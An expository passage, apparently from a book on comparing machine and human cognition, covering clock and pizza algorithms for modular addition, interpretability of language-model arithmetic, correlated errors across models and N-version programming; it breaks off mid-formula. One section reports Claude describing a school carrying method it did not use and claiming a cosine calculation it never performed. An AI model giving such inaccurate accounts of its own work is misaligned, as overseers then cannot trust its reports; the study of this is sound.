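The networks in Zhong and colleagues' experiments added numbers from 0 to 58, with sums wrapping around to 0 at 59. Nobody programmed them to use circles, but in training many of them came to represent each number as a point on a circle. The clock algorithm adds two numbers by adding their angles on the circle. On a clock face, for example, each hour takes up 30°, so 8 is 240° from 12 o'clock and 6 is 180°. Adding these gives 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, so 8 + 6 comes to 2 o'clock.

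A network doesn't hold an angle as a single number. It holds the two coordinates of the point, the cosine and sine of the angle, and has to combine them using the rule

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

and a similar rule for the sine. For 8 + 6 the cosine is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°. The rule requires the network to multiply something that depends on one input by something that depends on the other. The ordinary layers of a network are not well suited to this, because they form weighted sums and then set negative results to zero. Attention can do it, because it multiplies the values from one token by weights that depend on another.

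### The pizza algorithm

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The point halfway between 8 and 6 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 7 o'clock (210°), 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is again 2 o'clock.

The averages of other pairs with the same answer fall on the same line through the centre. The average of 11 and 3, for example, points towards 1 o'clock, and doubling 1 also gives 2. Each answer has its own line, and the points nearest each line form two opposite slices, hence the name.

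This method doesn't need to multiply one input by the other. Averaging is a weighted sum, and the network can approximately double an angle using absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Two units that set negative signals to zero can produce an absolute value. For 8 + 6, the simplest version of this shortcut gives about 63° instead of the exact 60°, which is much closer to 2 o'clock than to any other hour. The networks that Zhong and colleagues examined used a more complicated version.

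The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The pairs 2 and 8, and 3 and 9, also average to the centre, although the three sums have different answers (8, 10 and 12).

The formulas for the output scores show the problem. A network gives every possible answer *c* a score and picks the highest. Suppose that each step from one number to the next turns through an angle *w*, which is 30° on the clock face. For inputs *a* and *b*, the scores are

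clock: *Q* = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: *Q* = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the average from the centre. All the sums below have the answer 2, and the table compares its score with that of 3, one of the two nearest wrong answers:

| Sum | Clock: score for 2 | Clock: score for 3 | Pizza: score for 2 | Pizza: score for 3 |
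|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 8 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 9 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 10 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Since 59 is odd, no two numbers were exactly opposite, but many pairs came close, and a little noise could then change the answer. The network solved this by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. The steps on three of these circles were 17, 3 and 44 fifty-ninths of a turn. On the 17-step circle, 0 and 26 are almost opposite, so their average is only 0.03 from the centre. On the other two, it is 0.53 and 0.34 from the centre. When the scores from all the circles are added, one answer therefore scores clearly higher than the rest. When Zhong and colleagues left the network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

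Reordering alone would not make a 12-hour clock work, because numbers six apart are either opposite or in the same place on every such circle. But the network had also formed partner circles, on which every angle is doubled, and these do work for such pairs. Doubling puts 1 and 7 both at 60°, so their average is also at 60°, and the opposite point is at 240°, the position of the right answer, 8, on an ordinary clock. This method gives wrong answers for numbers that are close together, so it can only supplement the main circle. Zhong and colleagues think that the partner circles formed early in training and then became less important. Used alone, the partner circles got only 16.7% of the sums right.

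### Two tests for telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two single-layer transformers. One had ordinary attention, while in the other, attention always gave both numbers the same weight. They devised two tests to tell which algorithm a network used.

The gradient symmetry test compares how moving each input's point would affect an answer's score. The gradient for an input is the direction in which a small move of its point raises the score fastest. In the pizza algorithm, the score depends only on the average of the two points, so the two gradients are the same. In the clock algorithm, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is, so the gradients can differ. For 8 + 6, they are 60° apart. Gradient symmetry is the average cosine of the angle between the two gradients, over a sample of inputs and answers. It was 99.37% for the network with constant attention and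 33.36% for the one with ordinary attention.

The difference is large, but the lower figure doesn't quite match the clock formula. In an ideal clock, the angle between the gradients equals the angle between the two inputs, so the positive and negative cosines should cancel out and average about zero.

The other test, distance irrelevance, uses the scores of correct answers. In the pizza algorithm these depend on how far apart the inputs are, as the table shows. The test sorts the pairs by the difference *a* − *b* and calculates

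*q* = (average standard deviation within a group) / (standard deviation over all pairs).

*q* is 0 if the difference explains all the variation and close to 1 if it explains none. The network with constant attention had a *q* of 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention had 0.85. An ideal clock would give every correct answer the same score, but in the real network the score varied with the sum *a* + *b*, which Zhong and colleagues had not expected. They suspect that the network's last step, choosing the answer, was imperfect when they tested one circle at a time.

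They also checked how well each formula fitted the scores of the constant-attention network, one circle at a time. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the clock formula for about 75%. The two formulas overlap so much that even the wrong one will fit fairly well. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that on artificial data from a perfect pizza, the terms used in the clock account for 81% of the variation, and that the pizza's terms do equally well on data from a perfect clock.

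### Attention strength and width

To find out what makes a network adopt one algorithm or the other, Zhong and colleagues blended the two designs. They replaced the learned attention weights *M* with

*M*′ = α*M* + (1 − α)*J*,

where *J* gives every token the same weight. At α = 0 attention is constant, and at α = 1 it is ordinary attention. They trained many networks with α chosen at random, and in some runs they also varied the width, meaning how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, from 32 to 512.

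The networks switched from pizza to clock quite sharply as α rose, and wider networks switched at a higher α. Zhong and colleagues argue that extra width makes the ordinary layers more capable, while each attention weight is still a single number, so attention helps a wide network less. Some networks near the boundary seemed to be hybrids, perhaps with a clock on some circles and a pizza on others.

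All the networks in this comparison got every sum in the validation set right. A fairly small change in design seems to have produced two systems that were weakly but not strongly equivalent. However, the comparison covers only the networks that formed clean circles, which were 34% of those with one layer and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of those networks' algorithms for later work.

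### One algorithm or two

The result was unwelcome to researchers who hope that similar networks trained on similar data will develop similar solutions. If they do, understanding how one network works will help explain many others. Two papers from 2025, which share most of their authors, argue that modular addition is not a counterexample after all.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the clock and the pizza as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a calculation into smaller ones. To add 8 and 6 on a 12-hour clock, for example, one can work with the remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The remainders are 2 and 0 for 8, and 0 and 2 for 6, so the remainders of the sum are 2 and 2. The only hour with those remainders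 is 2 o'clock.

This doesn't work exactly for 59, which is prime, but McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks do something close to it. Each circle narrows the answer down to a different group of numbers that are near one another on that circle, and the right answer is the number that belongs to every group. The researchers proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number at which counting restarts. Clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention all followed this pattern. When counting restarted at 66, which isn't prime, the networks tended to use circles that matched its factors.

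McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections by visiting all the nearest points before moving further out. One programmer may store the points still to visit in a linked list and another in a queue, but both have written a breadth-first search. On this view, the clock and the pizza differ only in how they carry out a shared plan.

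The claim in Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, is stronger. Two numbers on a circle are given by two angles, and all the possible pairs of angles form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Modular addition turns each pair into one angle, so it is a map from the torus to a circle:

(cos *u*, sin *u*, cos *v*, sin *v*) → (cos(*u* + *v*), sin(*u* + *v*)).

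A network may keep the two angles separate until it computes the answer, or it may first average the points, which flattens the torus into a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that both routes factor the same map.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found the disc in trained networks, including the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. More than 99% of the variation in its relevant units lay in two dimensions, as in the pizza network. The units in both networks also responded most strongly when the inputs were close together on their circle, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as the mark of the pizza. After training hundreds of networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Only a network without attention that received the two numbers side by side kept the whole torus.

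Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that each of the two earlier tests sometimes failed to separate networks with ordinary attention from those with constant attention. The two designs still differed in gradient symmetry, by 0.77 on a standard measure of how far apart two sets of results are. The most dissimilar designs differed by 1.38. Some units in the networks with ordinary attention also responded to the sum of the angles, as units in a clock would. They think attention does a little multiplying, though not enough for the whole calculation.

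### Why the level of description matters

Part of this disagreement is about what to count as an algorithm, and part is about what the trained networks do. As procedures on paper, the clock and the pizza differ in their steps, since one adds angles and the other averages points. They also differ in their weaknesses, because the pizza on a single circle fails on opposite pairs. Whether they are "the same algorithm" depends on how much of this detail the description includes:

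| What we compare | Clock and pizza |
|---|---|
| Answers, with enough circles | Same |
| Plan of combining evidence from several circles | Same |
| Operation on the two points | Different |
| Effect of removing all circles but one | Different |

Bechtel and Mundale made a similar point about brains and mental states, which can seem alike or different depending on how finely we describe them. McCracken and colleagues use Marr's levels to explain why earlier papers disagreed, and they place their own abstract algorithm at the computational level. If it belongs there, Zhong and colleagues could still be right that the networks differ at the algorithmic level.

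A coarse description can also make it too easy to find agreement between networks. The map from the torus to the circle is modular addition expressed geometrically, so any network that represents numbers on a circle and gets every sum right must compute it in some form. We therefore learn little about how two networks work from finding that they share this map. Their shared strategy of narrowing down the answer is more informative, because a network that had memorised every sum could answer without it.

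Whether networks with ordinary attention really add angles is a question of fact, which the choice of level can't settle. The disc inside the published clock network is good evidence that they mostly don't, at least in the layer where Zhong and colleagues expected them to. If so, the two networks were more alike than the original tests suggested. But a description that makes them identical would have to leave out a difference in their behaviour. When Zhong and colleagues left each network with a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for some differences between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

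### Identical answers and different mechanisms

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) gives an exact example of how much two systems can differ while giving the same answers. Suppose one system stores a table with a separate set of scores for each sum, while another uses one rule for all sums, and both give the same answers with the same confidence. Altering one table entry changes the answer to only that sum, whereas altering the rule changes the answers to all of them.

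Lžičař counts the independent ways in which each system's predictions could change. When counting restarts at *p*, there are *p*² possible sums and *p* possible answers to each. Only the differences between the scores matter, so each sum has *p* − 1 of them. The counts are therefore

table: *p*²(*p* − 1)

shared rule: *p* − 1

On a 12-hour clock, the table allows 1,584 independent changes and the rule allows 11. The clock and pizza networks added numbers up to 58, for which the table allows 201,898 independent changes and the rule allows 58.

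This can't show which mechanism a trained network uses, because the count depends on which changes the researcher allows. When *p* was 5, Lžičař got a count of 100 by allowing any change to the weights, and a count of 4 from the same networks by allowing only changes that affected all the sums alike. Networks that had not yet learned anything gave the same counts.

The approach worked better on small transformers that Lžičař compiled from written programs, so the correct mechanism was known. He removed part of the mechanism and tested which candidate descriptions could predict the effect on new inputs. At the intermediate steps, the correct description predicted it almost perfectly, while the other named candidates were far off. But at the final step, 500 randomly chosen candidates did as well as the correct one. The paper doesn't compare the clock with the pizza, but it suggests that researchers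 can make such disputes more precise by saying in advance which parts of the network they will change and what each description predicts will happen.

### How language models add

A language model may do modular addition by reusing methods it learned for other tasks, which a network trained only on modular addition doesn't have. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Meta's Llama answers questions such as what time it will be four hours after 18:00. Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition rather than adding on a 24-hour circle. Its units track the sum on smaller circles, including ones that repeat every 2, 5 and 10. The method therefore depends on what else a system has learned, as well as on the task and the network's design.

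The best-known study of addition in a language model appears in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers trained a more readable network to imitate parts of Claude's internal processing and traced which of the new network's units, called features, contributed to an answer. They tested some of these explanations by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

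When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two paths at the same time. The rough path combined features for "near 36" and "near 60" to get a sum near 92. The exact path used only the last digits and a memorised entry: a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

Claude's method combines elements of the three routes to 65. Claude looked up the last digit in a table, but the table only had to cover single digits. It approximated the total, somewhat as a person does by rounding, but did not calculate a correction. It also did not carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the rough total already included it.

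Claude used the same table entry in tasks that didn't look like addition. In one text, it had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the entry changed the answer in the expected way.

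Lindsey and colleagues say that their method satisfactorily explains only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures a small part of what happens inside the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old model now, and newer ones may add numbers differently.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, gives a competing account. It found that three mid-sized language models represented numbers on a helix, a curve that circles as it climbs, and it proposes that the models add using a version of the clock algorithm. The two accounts may be compatible, since position around the helix could give the last digit and height could give the approximate size. But they come from different models and methods, so they could also describe different algorithms.

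### Claude's account of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens, which is the method people learn at school. The researchers had found a different method. When they traced the answer again in this longer conversation, they saw the same two paths as before.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why the explanation was wrong. Claude learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, usually by describing carrying. It learned to do addition separately, as training adjusted its weights to produce correct answers, and this process didn't require the explanation to match the calculation.

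If Ashkenazi and Najjar had given Claude their test, in which students said after each sum how they had done it, they would have recorded it as using the column method. The students' reports may still be accurate, because people may have better access to their own methods than Claude has to its own, and response times can provide a check. But Pylyshyn's warning about tidy explanations applies more strongly to Claude, which has learned from a vast number of them. Its reply is therefore very weak evidence of how it adds, though it is good evidence of how people describe addition.

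Claude's descriptions of its reasoning are sometimes accurate, though. When a model writes out its steps before giving an answer, the steps can be part of the calculation. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude needed the square root of 0.64 to reach an answer, and its written working matched an internal step that computed the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of a large number and claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no sign of a calculation. Invented working can be so convincing that a reader who sees only the text may not be able to tell it from real working.

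## Whether different systems make different mistakes

A system's mistakes are easier to observe than its methods. Researchers can rarely look inside a system as closely as they have looked inside small networks that do modular addition, and a system's description of its own method may be wrong. Suppose two pupils each get 80 sums out of 100 right, but one goes wrong when she has to carry and the other when a number contains a 7. They have the same score but very different problems. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, just as researchers could not use matching averages to tell the four models of air traffic controllers apart. The difference matters in practice because one system can catch another's mistakes only if it doesn't make them too.

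### Error consistency

To measure how far two systems fail on the same items, researchers often use error consistency. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters. Two systems answer the same questions, and they agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Error consistency is then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

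The expected agreement is what chance would produce. If the systems' accuracies are *p* and *q* and their mistakes are unrelated, it is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). For the two pupils this comes to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Suppose they actually agree on 84 of the 100 sums:

| | Ben right | Ben wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Anna wrong** | 8 | 12 |

The two systems share 12 mistakes, where chance would give them about four, so κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. κ would be 1 if they had missed the same 20 sums, and −0.25 if they had shared no mistakes.

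Geirhos and colleagues treat similar mistakes as necessary but not sufficient for two systems to be using the same strategy, since weakly equivalent systems make the same mistakes by different steps. "Necessary" is a little too strong, because two pupils who both add in columns and slip at random would err on the same problems only about as often as expected by chance, giving a κ near 0.

κ can also be high because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose both pupils always get the 60 easy sums right, and each has an even chance on each of the other 40. Each pupil still gets about 80 right, but they now agree on about 80, so κ is about 0.38. Yet on any particular hard sum, knowing one pupil's result doesn't help us predict the other's.

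The measure is also of little use for a system that rarely fails. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's κ with people approaches 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. If a person gets 80 out of 100 questions right and a model gets 99, κ can't exceed about 0.08, even if the model's only mistake is one the person also made.

### Image networks and people

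Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks, which recognise images by detecting small local patterns and combining them into larger ones. In the main experiments, ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Some pictures were outlines or silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

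On the pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, the average κ was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual system of primates, had no higher κ with people, but its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.71. The networks generally agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other. On the outlines, the most similar pair of networks had a κ of 0.79, although one had 18 layers and the other 121, and their layers were connected differently.

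Network design therefore seemed to make surprisingly little difference. But all 16 networks had learned from the same photographs, ImageNet, so their shared training may have mattered more than any similarity in their designs.

More recent networks make somewhat more human-like mistakes. *LAION-C* (2025), which used distorted images meant to challenge networks trained on pictures from across the web, found κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people. Its images differ from those used in 2020, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

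Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted distortions such as blurring and low contrast by how much they reduced people's accuracy. They left out images so distorted that people could only guess. Every model agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. When the distortion was mild, convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers, even though the transformers were often more accurate on clear images. When it was severe, the order reversed, and on some distortions the κ between convolutional networks and people fell almost to 0. Models trained on images together with text were the most consistently human-like.

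Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these differences may come from training as well as design. The models they tested, such as CLIP and BLIP, are also several years old, so today's models could do better or worse.

Xu and colleagues also counted how often two observers gave the same wrong answer. With low-contrast images, people tended to fail on the same pictures but rarely gave the same wrong answer. Error consistency does not capture this distinction because it counts any two wrong answers to the same picture as agreement.

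### Language models from different companies

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the stricter measure. They took the multiple-choice questions that two language models had both got wrong, and calculated how often the models had picked the same wrong answer. The data came from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
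|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a very low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and one attracts 60% of the wrong answers while the others attract 20% each. Two unrelated models that both got the question wrong would then agree 44% of the time. To produce 60% agreement this way, one option would have to attract about three-quarters of the wrong answers. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we choose.

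Tempting answers can't easily explain why some pairs of models agree more than others. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added about seven percentage points to agreement, and sharing a network design added about eight. On Helm, where many designs were secret, sharing a developer added only two points. Accuracy mattered much more there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones, even if different companies had built them.

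On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link with accuracy using a different measure, CAPA. Like κ, it adjusts for chance, but it also treats different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. If one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top choices differ but CAPA treats the models as very similar. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

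Question difficulty did not seem to explain this trend, since the models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. A preliminary analysis also suggested that a different network design, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make mistakes more diverse. This fits with the earlier comparisons of network designs, in which Mamba's clearest weakness was copying long strings, which exam-style questions hardly test.

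Neither team established why better models make more similar mistakes. The models may have learned from more of the same text. Faulty answer keys could also contribute, because when the key is wrong, good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

When one model marks another's work, mistakes they share can inflate the score, because the marker counts the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that models overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. Goel and colleagues tested nine models as markers, and all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

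The evidence from forecasting that different models make the same mistakes is less convincing than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two models that always forecast 50%, with no information about the questions, would therefore have perfectly correlated errors.

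### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that correlated failures are especially dangerous in safety systems with several layers, which rely on the layers failing under different conditions. Software engineers met this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system runs them all and uses the majority result. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are unrelated, they will fail together only once in a million cases.

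*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

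Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed. The students had also named very similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. Using 23 models from several companies and three programming languages, they obtained 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests. In the main test of a million cases, there were 429 cases on which at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115.

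Many of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three has a radius of 13. Models from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages. Ron and colleagues also compared pairs of programs written in different languages. In 146 pairs, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those, they failed on exactly the same cases.

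Majority voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times in a million on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. However, much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures.

Systems built separately may therefore still make the same mistakes. People who never meet may have had similar training, and models from rival companies may have learned from much of the same text. A misleading specification or a tempting shortcut can also lead people and models with little else in common to make the same mistake. Researchers who follow Sloman's advice and build different architectures should check how differently the systems fail, rather than assume that different designs produce different mistakes.

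### Fair tests for people and machines

A mistake may also reflect the test more than the ability of whoever takes it. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Someone who mishears a question may get it wrong despite knowing the answer, and a machine can fail for equally superficial reasons.

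Firestone recommended giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. For example, some networks confidently label patterns as familiar objects when people see only meaningless shapes. But the network has to choose a label from a fixed list, while people can say that they see nothing. People often guessed correctly when Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou asked them which label a network had chosen.

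The philosopher Cameron Buckner warned in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021) that researchers often compare machines with an idealised picture of human thought. They may then excuse a person's error as a slip but treat the same error by a machine as proof that it understands nothing. In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf described two ways to underestimate a machine. Researchers can overlook a feature of the test that keeps a capable model from doing well, or dismiss an effective method because people don't use it. The second is close to the objection Turing raised against his own test.

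Google DeepMind has proposed a framework meant to avoid both. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, start from ten human faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and would compare each machine with a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They judge what a system achieves, not how. They also think it likely that machines have processes people lack, and that some human processes don't matter for machines.

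Under the framework, people and machines get the same instructions, response format and tools. This prevents obvious unfairness, such as letting a model look up a historical date that people have to remember. But the same conditions can still affect people and machines differently. If the task is to count the letters in a written word, a person sees each letter, while a language model receives tokens that may each cover several letters. A model that fails may be able to count but lack easy access to the letters. Burnell and colleagues mention such trouble with spelling as a sign that machines perceive text in their own imperfect way.

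### Mistakes on questions that people find easy

Many of these difficulties arise in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept a group only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question, and they chose questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. This selection favours people, so the exam can't show how often models fail at simple questions in everyday use.

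The top five models got 96–98% of the questions right on a single attempt, while people got 91% of the original questions right. The models did less well when they had to answer all four variants of a question correctly four times each. The top five did this for an average of 86% of the groups, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, did it for 92%. Kelly and colleagues did not give people this test. Someone who made mistakes at random on 9% of questions would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time, so the result doesn't show that people are more reliable.

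Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. In 31% of wrong answers, the model misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, and in 23% it miscounted objects. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, classified the mistakes by cause, and a Google model agreed with it 84% of the time. Images appeared in 58% of the questions, which would explain much of the high rate of visual errors, but not all of it.

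People got 84% of the visual questions right but only 76% of those on mathematics and following rules, whereas the models got 83% and 98%. Across 19 narrower types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The human figures cover 315 candidate questions and the models' figures cover only the 136 originals that were kept, but five earlier models showed the same order of difficulty on all 315.

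People and models made some of the same mistakes. When asked about an event that had never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty. In 8% of their wrong answers, the models similarly accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose details had changed.

Firestone's distinction also helps interpret the models' other failures. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had less opportunity to reason before answering, the share of mathematical groups it got completely right fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but the share of visual groups fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. The extra mathematical mistakes therefore came from the test conditions, while most of the visual mistakes remained even when the model had more opportunity to reason. The visual mistakes still may not reflect a lack of competence, because the models had no tools for enlarging part of an image. Kelly and colleagues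 also counted refusals as failures, which lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 67.4% to 63.0%, although a refusal isn't evidence that a model couldn't have answered.

The 18 models, from three companies, tended to fail the same questions. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused little trouble. In groups where at least three models failed, the hardest question accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on random questions in the group. Questions that all four people had solved were no easier for the models than those that one person had missed. Selecting questions that earlier models had failed may have exaggerated the overlap in the models' mistakes, but 16 of the 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished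 collecting the questions.

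## Whether different designs end up with the same representations

The overlap in mistakes raises a broader worry that capable systems will end up representing the world in much the same way whatever their design. If they do, researchers will learn little from building and comparing different architectures. A well-known hypothesis from 2024 holds that neural networks are converging in this way. Several teams tested it in 2026, and much of their disagreement is about how to measure similarity.

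### Two measures on four items

A network represents a picture or a word as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. The numbers in one network don't correspond to those in another, so researchers compare the relations between points, such as which items each network places close together.

Suppose three networks each represent a cat, a horse, a bicycle and a lorry with two numbers per item. When plotted, the items in each network form the corners of a rectangle, with animals on the left, vehicles on the right, small things at the top and large things at the bottom. The rectangle is 11 wide and 10 tall in network A, 10 wide and 11 tall in B, and 50 wide and 10 tall in C.

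Neighbour overlap is the share of each item's *k* nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, averaged over all items. With *k* = 1, only the single nearest neighbour counts. The cat's nearest neighbour is the horse in A and C, but the bicycle in B. The other items follow the same pattern, so the overlap is 1 between A and C and 0 between A and B. Two unrelated networks would score about a third, because each item has three possible neighbours.

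Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities. First we put the centre of each rectangle at zero. Then, for each pair of items, we multiply their horizontal positions, multiply their vertical positions, and add the results. The total is large when two items lie in the same direction from the centre, and negative when they lie in opposite directions. These are the cat's similarities:

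| Network | Cat with itself | Horse | Bicycle | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55.25 | 5.25 | −5.25 | −55.25 |
| B | 55.25 | −5.25 | 5.25 | −55.25 |
| C | 650 | 600 | −600 | −650 |

If *K* and *L* are the full tables for two networks, then

CKA = Σ *K*<sub>ij</sub>*L*<sub>ij</sub> / √(Σ *K*<sub>ij</sub>² · Σ *L*<sub>ij</sub>²).

This measure is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Here it is 0.98 for A and B, and 0.80 for A and C. So A is more like B by this measure, but more like C by the other. The results can differ because a slight stretch can change every nearest neighbour and a large one can change none.

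### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks with different designs, tasks and kinds of data "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and networks that learn from either will gradually come to represent the reality behind them.

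Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by neighbour overlap. The models that did well on more visual tasks had representations more similar to one another. They then used captioned pictures from Wikipedia to compare how vision models arranged the pictures with how language models arranged the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement resembled that of the vision models.

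However, the overlap between language and vision models never rose above 0.16. With the settings of a later replication, which used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours for each, that score means the two models share on average between one and two neighbours out of ten. Chance would produce about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but most of the neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference.

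"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence, which could all operate together. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best of those options. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger networks.

Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Some networks learn to make the similarity of two things match

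log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))],

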